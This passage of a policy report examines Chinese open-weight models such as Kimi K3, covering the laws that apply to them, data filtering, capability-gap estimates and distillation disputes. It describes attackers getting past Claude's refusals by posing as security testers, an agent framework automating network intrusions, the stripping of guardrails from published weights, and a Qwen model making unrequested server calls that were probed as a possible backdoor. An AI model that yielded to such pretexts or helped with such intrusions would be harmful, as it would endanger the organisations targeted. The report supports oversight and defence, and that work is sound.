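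| Cloud host | The same, plus the host's own filters and account checks | The host can block requests and close accounts | Filing in China if it serves the public there; no duty under SB 53 for hosting alone |
| Application builder | The same, plus the builder's filters and limits on agents | The builder can change the instructions, remove tools or switch models | Filing or registration in China; duties for high-impact uses in South Korea; EU model duties only after very extensive retraining |
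| User with a private copy | Whatever the user leaves in place | Nobody can monitor the copy or switch it off remotely | General law, such as the criminal law on hacking |

Moonshot had the most control before it published the weights. After UK AISI and CAISI reported on K3's weak cyber safeguards, the company could have postponed publication and trained the model further, but neither body could order it to. Forkast (2026) warned that people would be able to remove K3's remaining guardrails and run it offline. The model's licence, a modified standard open-source licence, offers little protection because an anonymous attacker has no reason to obey it.

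Hugging Face could delete K3's files, but people who already had them could share them elsewhere. Something similar happened with ARTEX, an open-source program that directs AI models in attacks on computer networks. Its developer withdrew the code in October 2026 because of misuse, but copies still circulate, including a commercial edition, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*.

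Cloud hosts matter more for K3 than for smaller models. Moonshot AI recommends running it on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI. Few people own that many, so most users will need a company to run K3 for them. That company can watch for attacks and ban customers, but the laws described so far seldom require it to do either, and a host that competes on price may not want to pay for monitoring.

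The high cost also keeps some attackers away. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reported that researchers had not recorded any hacking incident involving K3 and believed it was too expensive for hackers to run. This protection is likely to weaken as hardware gets cheaper and smaller models improve.

Application builders decide what a model can do beyond writing text. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge quoted by Hall, says much of the danger lies in the harness, the software that turns a chatbot into an agent. Moonshot warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf, and tells builders to give it explicit limits if it must stay within well-defined boundaries. Careful builders can add back some of the protection lost when the weights were published, but others may give K3 access to a company's files without reading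 the warning.

### How widely people use Chinese open-weight models

In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models, were Chinese open-weight models, according to a Mozilla report cited by Hall. The report ranked models by the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that they processed. The ranking doesn't measure share of the whole market, because it leaves out everyone who uses ChatGPT or Claude directly. A few customers who run agents all day can also use more tokens than thousands of people who ask short questions.

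Hugging Face hosted more than 100,000 modified versions (derivatives) of Alibaba's Qwen models in March, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China. Each derivative may have different safeguards, so a test of Alibaba's original may not apply to it. The count is a poor measure of how many people use Qwen, since some derivatives may have hardly any users.

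These models are popular partly because they cost less. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5 cost about a quarter as much per token as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, according to Luong, although both scored the same on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

The two counts concern different safety problems. Models used through OpenRouter run on a hosted service, where a company can still refuse a customer. Downloaded derivatives can run where no company sees them, and there is no reliable count of how many do.

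### What happened when attackers used Claude and DeepSeek

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organisations. The attackers got past Claude's refusals by pretending to run legitimate security tests. Anthropic noticed the activity, closed the accounts and warned the affected organisations. The model's safeguards had failed, but Anthropic could still intervene because the attackers needed its servers for every step.

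In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike described a larger campaign by Vapor Panda, another group with links to China. Within 11 days of starting on 17 October, the group had used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications companies, and American defence and semiconductor companies. ARTEX ran mostly on DeepSeek but also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify.

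A human operator chose the targets and gave instructions in Chinese. A main agent passed the work to other agents, which planned the attack, ran commands and recorded their findings. If one route into a network failed, they tried another. In one intrusion, the planning agents alone processed about 1.4 billion tokens of input.

The attackers used familiar techniques, so the main change was in speed and scale. A CrowdStrike executive said that a human hacker typed up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500 (The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026)). CrowdStrike confirmed in its own report that the attackers had been active inside nine organisations. The Vanguard USA, citing the news site CyberScoop, reports about 140 compromised targets, but this includes cases where CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the intrusion had succeeded.

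The published reports do not establish whether Vapor Panda ran downloaded weights or used a hosted service, so they do not show that DeepSeek was unable to stop the group. If Vapor Panda used DeepSeek's own service, DeepSeek could have closed its accounts, as Anthropic did with its attackers. If it used another company's service, that company could have acted. There would have been no account to close only if the group ran the weights on its own machines.

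The security company Kaspersky described a clearer example of the last situation a few days later. According to Help Net Security, Chinese-speaking attackers broke into educational institutions in Africa and Latin America, using a language model that ran on their own control server. Its report does not name the model. Investigators could look for the server and the stolen passwords, but they had no supplier to ask for help.

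Weak refusals may attract hackers to a model as much as open weights do. Charles Li of TeamT5, a Taiwanese security research company, told NDTV that Chinese hackers prefer DeepSeek because it is fairly powerful and has "very low cyber guardrails", while the safeguards on Western models take much more effort to bypass. Hackers don't need to alter a model that already gives them the help they want. Some attacks would be harder if DeepSeek trained its models to refuse more of these requests, even though a skilled group could undo that training.

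Account controls have limits too. TeamT5 found that another group had used Claude Code to move through a Taiwanese technology company's systems. A small company that sells hacking tools asked ChatGPT for help with software to decrypt a victim's Signal messages. Banned users can open new accounts or switch to another supplier, and ARTEX's documentation suggests that it also works with models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Bans still help because they interrupt attacks and can alert the victims, but nobody can ban a user from a private copy of a model.

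### Which laws a model's training compute triggers

California, the EU and South Korea all use training compute to decide which developers have the heaviest duties. A common formula gives a rough estimate:

Training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers stored in the weights. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to process the text and about four more to calculate how the parameter should change. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so the formula counts only the active parameters.

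Training a model with 50 billion active parameters on 60 trillion tokens would take 6 × 50 billion × 60 trillion = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That size is realistic, since DeepSeek V4 Pro has 49 billion active parameters, according to GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

The formula should use active parameters, not total parameters. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that the model has 32 billion active parameters out of 1 trillion in total and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. With active parameters, the formula gives about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Total parameters would give 9.3 × 10²⁵, about 31 times as many, and wrongly put K2 close to California's threshold.

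Kimi K3 has about 104 billion active parameters. At that size, it would cross the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations after 16 trillion training tokens, only slightly more than K2 used, and the 10²⁶ threshold after 160 trillion. Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max on 36 trillion tokens, according to Luong, so K3 very probably lies between the two thresholds.

This is consistent with the best published estimate, in which Epoch AI puts the Chinese models with the most training compute at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and no Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 is thought to have reached 10²⁶ (ChinaTalk (2026)). The table uses Epoch AI's figure for K3.

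| Rule | Test | Model trained with 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations | Kimi K3, at about 2 × 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU, systemic-risk duties | More than 10²⁵ operations | Presumed covered | Presumed covered |
| South Korea, duties for very large systems | At least 10²⁶ operations, along with other criteria | Not covered | Not covered |
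| China, filing | Public service in mainland China, regardless of compute | Covered only if someone offers such a service | Moonshot's public chatbot covered, published weights not |
| China, draft export controls | 10²⁶ operations, 2 trillion parameters in total, or a leading global position | Depends on total size and rank | Above the size threshold, though the draft exempts technology that is already public |

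The EU is therefore the only one of the four with rules in force that would require Moonshot to assess and reduce K3's cyber risks. K3's open licence does not exempt Moonshot from these duties. Moonshot could argue that K3 is an exception despite the compute used to train it, or that publishing the weights on a foreign website did not place K3 on the EU market.

The result for California is more certain than the one for the EU. K3's compute would have to be five times the estimate to reach SB 53's threshold, but half the estimate would put it at the EU's. SB 53 also counts later training, such as practice on programming tasks, which the formula leaves out. That training would have to use four times as much compute as the original run to bring K3 under California's law.

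A company that adapts K3 is unlikely to take over Moonshot's duties. Under the EU's one-third rule, it would do so only if the adaptation used almost 7 × 10²⁴ operations, more than twice what the formula gives for training Kimi K2. Someone could remove K3's refusals and publish the altered version using far less than that.

Compute thresholds also become less strict as developers use computing power more efficiently. Moonshot says K3's design is about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's. If that is right, training K3 with 2 × 10²⁵ operations achieved about as much as 5 × 10²⁵ would have with K2's design. ChinaTalk adds that operation counts underestimate models that use only a small part of their parameters at a time, a common design in China, where computing power is scarce.

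Counting total parameters would avoid that problem, but developers could then build models just below the limit. A Commission spokesperson told Pinsent Masons that the EU should add measures of capability to its threshold. Tests of what a model can do would indicate its danger better than its compute does, though regulators would need to run them before the model's release.

### Filtering dangerous material out of the training data

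A developer can try to keep a model from learning a dangerous skill by filtering its training data. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026, Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the simulated tasks the model practised on, but kept general programming material. Filtering is harder to undo than a trained refusal, because restoring a missing skill requires finding suitable data and training the model on it, whereas a model trained to refuse still has the knowledge.

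Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro with a similar version without these measures by having each try to find and exploit software flaws in a controlled environment. The Indian Express's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* notes that nobody had independently verified the results.

| Model | Score on Moonshot's cyber test |
|---|---|
| Predecessor | 33% |
| K3.1 Pro, filtered | 81.0% |
| Similar version, unfiltered | 90.5% |

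Moonshot's filtering lowered K3.1 Pro's score by 9.5 points, but the model still scored 48 points more than its predecessor. Without filtering, the increase would have been 57.5 points, so filtering prevented about a sixth of it. The filtered model missed twice as much of the test as the unfiltered one (19% against 9.5%), which could matter in an attack where one failed step ruins the rest. But an attacker who switched from the old model to K3.1 Pro would still get a far better tool.

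Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that, according to Moonshot, better general programming data also improved the model's cyber skills. This is plausible, because finding a flaw to fix it is much of the work needed to exploit it. Colville concludes that filtering slows the growth of cyber abilities but doesn't stop it while general programming skills keep improving. Filtering might work better against biological weapons if the dangerous knowledge is easier to separate from ordinary science, but Moonshot's experiment did not test this.

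Artificial Analysis also tested K3.1 Pro and gave it the highest cybersecurity score of any open-weight model. It noted that, unlike Alibaba's Qwen, the model refused no questions on safety grounds. Moonshot could have combined filtering with trained refusals. The refusals might have stopped people who lacked the skill or patience to remove them, though a skilled attacker would have done so.

Moonshot published the weights on 5 November. It had said that it aimed "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and the model scored slightly below Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cyber test. This limit is weak because Anthropic lets only selected organisations use Mythos 5. An open model just below it greatly expands the capabilities available to ordinary attackers, even if it does not extend what AI can do. The limit also rises whenever a competitor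 builds a stronger model, even one it never releases publicly.

### How Tencent, Z.ai and Alibaba limited their releases

Tencent also filtered the training data for Hy4, which it released on 4 November. According to Sunil and Baptista's *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*, it limited cybersecurity training to defensive work, such as finding and fixing flaws. The Straits Times article of the same title lists what Tencent removed: exploit development, reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions) and penetration testing (security staff attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

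Tencent's specialists found no sign that Hy4 posed a higher risk of helping users break into software, and judged that it could not meaningfully help with harmful biological experiments. The effect of filtering is easier to judge from Moonshot's comparison with an unfiltered model than from these general conclusions. But Tencent put Hy4 into use first and promised to publish the weights later, together with a report on its safety tests. If it publishes the report early enough, outsiders could point out problems while Tencent can still hold the weights back.

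Filtering may also make Hy4 less useful to defenders, such as a company that wants to examine its own network, because security staff do penetration tests and reverse engineering every day.

Before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, Z.ai carried out security reviews and alerted organisations to flaws in their systems, as Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg. This gave the organisations a chance to fix the flaws before attackers got the model. It helps only with flaws that Z.ai found in time and the owners fixed. Attackers can still use the published model to look for new ones.

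Alibaba went furthest by withholding the weights of the latest version of its flagship Qwen model. It can therefore still close an attacker's account, as Anthropic did in 2025.

The reasons for this new caution are hard to separate. Ding and Anderson link the releases to the Chinese government's October proposal to ban exports of some offensive cyber technology. But Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro about a week after the proposal, which was too little time to filter the data and train the model. It must have decided to filter earlier, perhaps because it expected new rules or worried about misuse. For Alibaba, revenue was probably at least as important.

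Chinese developers took more precautions with releases in late 2026 than DeepSeek had with V3.2 a year earlier. The precautions were mostly voluntary, and the companies decided whether they were sufficient. Li Xiaojian of Fangcun AI told Ding and Anderson that filtering offers a good balance of cost and effectiveness, but that no current method can eliminate the risk.

### The case for publishing weights

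One argument for open weights is that outsiders can find faults the developer has missed or kept quiet about. In autumn 2026 the research firm Cohere Labs found that a local copy of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried to send a short line of text to an Alibaba server in fewer than one in 100,000 tasks. It also tried to download files from another Alibaba server without being asked. Many companies run models locally to keep their data inside the company.

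Other security firms had the same model and could repeat the experiment. Zenity Labs looked for a trigger, which would have suggested a deliberate backdoor, and found none. The firms concluded that a training accident was more likely, according to Colville, though none could rule out a backdoor. Open weights let outsiders quickly establish what Qwen did, but they would probably have needed the training data and code to learn why.

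Open weights can also help defenders. Hugging Face's staff used GLM-5.2 to analyse the July attack after two Claude models refused much of the work. Foerster says that some providers give special access to researchers who study defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations secure their software, including old systems that receive little attention.

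Developers of closed models can answer that they could give trusted defenders a less restricted version. Anthropic does this with Mythos 5, but only for a small number of companies in its Glasswing programme, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). A small hospital or town council is unlikely to be among them, so the defensive argument for open weights will remain strong for such organisations until providers can vet and admit many more defenders.

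Supporters of open weights also worry about concentration of power. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist quoted by Hall, questions leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies. A closed provider can raise its price, change the model or cut off a country, while a customer with the weights can move to another host. Openness spreads power only so far, because most people can't run a model that needs 64 accelerators. But a customer who can choose between ten hosts is still less dependent than one with a single supplier.

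### The case against publishing weights

Opponents of open release point out that a model cannot be withdrawn once it is published, as Stable Diffusion 1.5 showed. According to Colville, a DeepSeek researcher acknowledged at a conference in November 2026 that openness could amplify AI's safety problems, but added that closed models also carry risks.

Supporters of openness reply that withholding one model achieves little when attackers can get another. Stoica doubts that restrictions on American companies would keep comparable capabilities from malicious people elsewhere. This was a good argument while Chinese developers published nearly everything, but it became weaker in autumn 2026, when Alibaba withheld its flagship and Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' cyber abilities. If the strongest developers in the United States and China held back the same dangerous abilities, attackers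 would have to wait longer for them.

A second objection is that attackers may benefit sooner than defenders. A company that learns of a flaw has to test a fix and install it on every affected machine, while an attacker needs only one machine that the company missed. AI agents would make this worse if, as CrowdStrike expects, they let small teams attack many targets at once (The National Law Review, *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*, 2026).

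Defenders can use the same agents to search their own systems, so attackers' advantage need not last. But a town council with one technician may take months to act on what the agents find. Early access for defenders, like that in Anthropic's programme, or warnings before publication, like Z.ai's, would give such organisations more time.

The case for openness is convincing for models that give attackers little they cannot already get. Researchers can examine these models, small organisations can afford them, and keeping them closed would prevent few attacks. The case is much less convincing for K3.1 Pro, whose cyber score was 48 points higher than its predecessor's even after filtering. Before publishing the weights of a model like that, the developer should at least give defenders a head start and let outsiders test an altered copy. California, South Korea and China do not legally require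 either precaution, and the EU's general duty to reduce risks does not specify them.

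## The capability gap: how it is measured and whether it is shrinking

An open-weight model is more useful to attackers if it nearly matches the best closed models than if it is a year behind them. Researchers measure this gap as a difference in test scores or as a lag in months, and it can grow on one measure while staying the same on the other.

### Why points and months can disagree

The capability gap can be measured as a difference in score between two models on the same date, or as a lag in time. Researchers calculate the capability lag by finding when a leading model first reached the follower's score. If a follower released in June matches a score that a leading model first reached in February, its lag is four months.

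If the leading models gain 15 points a year on some index, a follower with a four-month lag is 5 points behind. If the leaders speed up to 30 points a year and the follower stays four months behind, the difference grows to 10 points, which could be mistaken for a longer lag. The opposite mistake is also possible. If a follower stays 8 points behind while the leaders speed up by the same amount, its lag falls from 6.4 months to 3.2, although the difference in points has not changed.

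Models improve in jumps, which makes it harder to reconcile the gap in months with the gap in points. Epoch AI finds that the leading models have gained about 14 points a year on its capabilities index since September 2024. At that rate, a four-month lag would equal less than 5 points, but in May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models were on average four months and 8 points behind.

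Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. The lag depends only on when the leading models passed K2.6's level, not on how far they have gone since. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's range for K2.6 is 148 to 159, which overlaps with the range for GPT-5.5 Pro, so a difference of a point or two means little.

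### How CAISI's scale works

CAISI uses a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students by their exam answers. The method assigns each model a level of ability and each task a level of difficulty, and assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between the two. CAISI finds the levels that best fit the results of 35 models on about 15 sets of tests.

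The scale is expressed in odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. An extra 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten:

Odds ratio = 10^(difference in points ÷ 400)

A lead of 200 points therefore multiplies the odds by about 3.2.

CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and gave it 800 points, compared with 1,260 for GPT-5.5. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time. On a hard task that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 61% of the time. On an easy task that V4 Pro solves 95% of the time, both models are close to 100%, so a test made up of easy tasks would hardly show the gap.

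The method's main weakness is that it gives each model a single level of ability. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking gets a number in between that describes neither ability well. CAISI partly avoids this by calculating a separate scale for cyber tasks.

### Estimates up to December 2026

CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, while Epoch AI usually compares open-weight models with closed ones, whatever their country. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking. The GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, and the engineer Sebastian Raschka have each tracked the lag with indexes from Artificial Analysis. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives Epoch AI's average for Chinese models.

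| Published | Follower | Matched model or group | Subject | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best open-weight models | Closed frontier | General | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5 | General | 8 months | CAISI |
| May 2026 | Best open-weight models | Closed frontier | General | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | General | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
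| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | General | 6 months | CAISI |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Cyber | 4 months | CAISI |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Closed frontier | Cyber | 4–7 months | UK AISI |
| September 2026 | Open-weight models | Closed models | Visual reasoning | 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Closed frontier | Cyber | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| December 2026 | Chinese models, on average | US frontier | General | 7 months | ChinaTalk |
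| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | General | 2 months | Raschka |

CAISI named the models that GLM-5.2 matched, and the gaps in months in the two July rows come from the models' release dates. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, about six months after GPT-5.2 and four months after Opus 4.6.

The two-month figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro depends on which dates are compared. Raschka found that Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 64 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights. Counting instead to K3.1 Pro's launch on Moonshot's own service, on 23 October, gives 52 days. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives 93 days, but that seems to be Fable 5.1's age on 3 December, when Raschka took his latest scores.

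### Contamination and the choice of tests

V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old in DeepSeek's results, but in CAISI's it matched a model that was eight months old. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, while DeepSeek chose which tests to report.

Contamination may also explain some of the difference. Contamination happens when test questions, or close copies of them, end up in a model's training data, so the model can reproduce memorized answers instead of working them out. CAISI guards against this with PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language. The table compares PortBench with some public tests, using CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and two Anthropic models.

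| Test | Availability | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 98.6% | 97.1% | 99.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 91.4% | 90.9% | 92.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Public | 75.3% | 87.1% | 89.6% |
| PortBench (rewriting software) | Private | 41.7% | 60.7% | 80.1% |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Public | 39.3% | 48.4% | 65.6% |
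| ExploitBench (developing exploits) | Public | 21.4% | 38.1% | 57.2% |

GLM-5.2 scored about half as much as Mythos Preview on PortBench, although it appeared to have caught up in mathematics and science. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found that it scored significantly below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

Contamination cannot explain everything, though, because GLM-5.2 also did much worse on the two public hacking tests. These tests are harder, so the models have more room to differ. In mathematics, all three models score so close to 100% that the test no longer separates them.

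*How far behind are open models*, a comparison of public and private tests, found the same overall trend in both, but public tests understated the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also mentions that private tests can overstate the gap, because researchers who want to keep a test private may run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a poor host can lower a model's score.

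### Kimi K3.1 Pro's changing position

At its launch in October 2026, K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Only Claude Opus 5.5, with 58, and two other closed models scored higher. Before the launch, the best open-weight model was 12 points behind. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, noted that K3.1 Pro had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

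A month later, the results were very different. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives 47 points to Moonshot's K3.1 Pro and 65 to Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2, a difference of 18. The results changed because Artificial Analysis had revised how it calculates the index and Anthropic had released a stronger model, not because Moonshot's model had become worse. EconoTimes, reporting on the same index, puts the difference at only 11 to 12 points.

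Raschka avoids the first problem by using a fixed version of another Artificial Analysis index for every model since May 2024. On 3 December, Fable 5.2 had 368 points and K3.1 Pro had 337. A fixed index makes dates easier to compare, but it may miss skills that became important after its tests were chosen.

K3.1 Pro did particularly well as an agent. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents that work through a computer's command line, it scored 65.7%, compared with 66.4% for Opus 5.5 and 13% for Kimi K3. On the cyber test where it trailed Mythos 5, the difference was 3 points, according to Colville. That would be a large improvement in three months, but Moonshot itself reported the comparison, and a small difference on one test does not prove that the two models are about equally dangerous.

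### American models that the public cannot see

Most estimates of the gap use release dates, so they understate China's lag if American companies keep their best models internal for longer than Chinese companies do. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic very probably have much better internal models than Z.ai and Moonshot, and that Chinese developers keep improving their models while American developers test theirs before release.

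ChinaTalk adds two months to Epoch AI's seven-month figure for this reason. The extra two months are a personal estimate, which outsiders cannot check without knowing when each company finished training. The adjustment is more useful for judging who leads in research than what attackers can do, because an unreleased model does not help an attacker unless someone steals it or it escapes its developer's control.

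### How far to trust CAISI's figures

The Commerce Department has an interest in showing an American lead, and there are also technical reasons for caution. Outsiders cannot check the questions in PortBench, one of the tests on which Chinese models do worst, and CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score on the hacking puzzles from only some of the tasks.

A model's results also depend on how testers run it. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower in mathematics when CAISI tested it without the instructions Z.ai had supplied. CAISI used those instructions for its published results, but agents may need adjustments that nobody thought to make. UK AISI says its set-up probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because the institute did not try to get the best performance from each one.

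UK AISI's results are nevertheless a good reason to take CAISI seriously. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on a set of 70 short hacking tasks, and CAISI had also judged the two models to be about equal in cyber ability. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at its release, which a centre determined to belittle Chinese AI would be unlikely to publish.

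### Whether the lag is shrinking

Government tests suggest the lag shrank between 2025 and the middle of 2026. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was still worse at hacking and programming tasks than Opus 4, which was more than five months older. By June 2026, GLM-5.2 had matched a four-month-old model in cyber capability. CAISI's general estimate fell from eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2, and UK AISI's cyber estimate fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months.

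Companies also find that open-weight models can do more of their work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's models commercially successful, whereas hardly anyone had used DeepSeek's R1 for valuable work. A model can become good enough for most customers while still well behind the frontier.

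But several results suggest the gap may not be shrinking. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says the open-weight lag widened slightly between October 2025 and May 2026, from about three months to four. UK AISI warned that its narrower estimate did not show whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps in cyber ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

Kimi K3 had not repeated them by July. It scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The most serious result in this test is an exploit that lets the attacker run any code on the target. UK AISI and CAISI found that K3 achieved this on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20. In the simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step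 17 of 32 on average, ahead of GLM-5.2's 11 but far behind the leaders' 28.5.

Z.ai's August results for GLM-5.3 suggested a much smaller gap. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, and beat both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI then ran GLM-5.3 on several cyber tests and estimated that it was six to seven months behind. Epoch AI's estimate deserves more weight because it did not come from Z.ai. However, it came out a week before K3.1 Pro and may already be too high.

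Raschka's longer series also shows no steady decline in the gap. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B trailed the closed frontier by 71 days in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 by 130 days in January 2025, Kimi K3 by 95 days in July 2026 and K3.1 Pro by 64 days that November. An American open-weight model was almost as close to the frontier in 2024 as the best Chinese one is now.

The lag in cyber ability probably shrank up to the summer of 2026, but the general lag seems to have fluctuated around half a year. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations consistently put Chinese models behind during the past year, while people kept describing China as catching up.

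Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects the capability gap to widen in the near term, as American companies make their models harder to copy and the US government limits Chinese developers' access to computing power abroad. Ahmed reports that the gap could reach nine months.

### Computing power and published research

American companies' largest advantage is computing power. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much as their Chinese counterparts, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. IFP calculates that this advantage alone should give the United States a lead of about 13 months.

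Sixteen times as much computing power is four doublings. If every doubling helps equally, each would account for a little more than three months of the gap. This explains how a country with so much less hardware can stay within a year of the leader, and it means that a Chinese developer that doubled its computing power would catch up by only about three months.

Chinese developers also make advances of their own. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* notes that DeepSeek found ways to get more out of fewer chips, and that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China. But American developers can also use the methods that Chinese companies publish, and they have far more hardware to try them on. ChinaTalk therefore doubts that more efficient methods alone explain why China is so close.

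A follower can save money by waiting. Developers train agents on practice tasks in simulated environments, and the newest environments are expensive. If sellers offer the same ones for a tenth of the price a few months later, a follower can get much the same training for far less. Followers also learn from others' research posts which methods work, which saves them from paying for failed experiments.

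### The dispute over training on rivals' outputs

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. For example, a developer can ask a leading model to solve thousands of programming problems and train its own model to imitate the solutions. Companies often do this with their own models. The dispute concerns Chinese developers that allegedly did it with American models without permission.

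In February 2026, Anthropic accused Chinese developers of collecting about 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 13 million of them to MiniMax, mostly on programming by agents. In September, it described a campaign by Alibaba involving 151 million exchanges and also named Z.ai and Moonshot. OpenAI said it had stopped an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot.

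Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation and attributes them to changes in the model's design, according to VOA. Both explanations could be partly true, because a developer could improve its design and also train on Claude's answers. Anthropic and OpenAI can see suspicious accounts on their services but not what a rival later did with the data, so the number of exchanges is better evidence that someone collected data than that the data made K3 a strong model. Anthropic and OpenAI also compete with the companies they accuse.

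IFP estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months that China should lose through its lack of computing power. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the lag that Epoch AI observes. The match may be partly luck, because IFP had little evidence, mainly experiments such as those in which DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's outputs.

American companies' countermeasures could provide a better test. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers collect 90 to 99% less data as a result. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to less than 1%. If distillation matters as much as IFP thinks, the lag should grow during 2027, although this effect would be hard to separate from that of the limits on computing power.

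These protections have limits. An agent that works on a customer's computer has to send that computer the commands to run, so the customer can record them even if the agent's reasoning is hidden. A rival that does this can check whether the resulting program works and train on the successful examples. Resellers in China also offer access to Claude through foreign accounts, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data.

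The sources of China's progress also affect what would happen if American companies slowed down. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates home-grown abilities from those that depend on American models, chips or research. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies held back new models for another six months, Chinese companies would have six months' less progress to copy, so the gap might hardly change. This is plausible for the part of China's progress that depends on access to American models. But its home-grown progress would continue, so a long enough pause would still reduce the American lead.

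### Followers outside China

CAISI, UK AISI and Epoch AI concentrate on the strongest Chinese or open-weight models, so their lag estimates are of little use for judging France's Mistral. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in June 2026, so Mistral's downloadable models were probably at least as far behind the frontier. A European government that wants to rely on Mistral should not assume that a four-month average for the best open-weight models applies to Mistral's models. The same is true of Cohere in Canada and the Korean developers.

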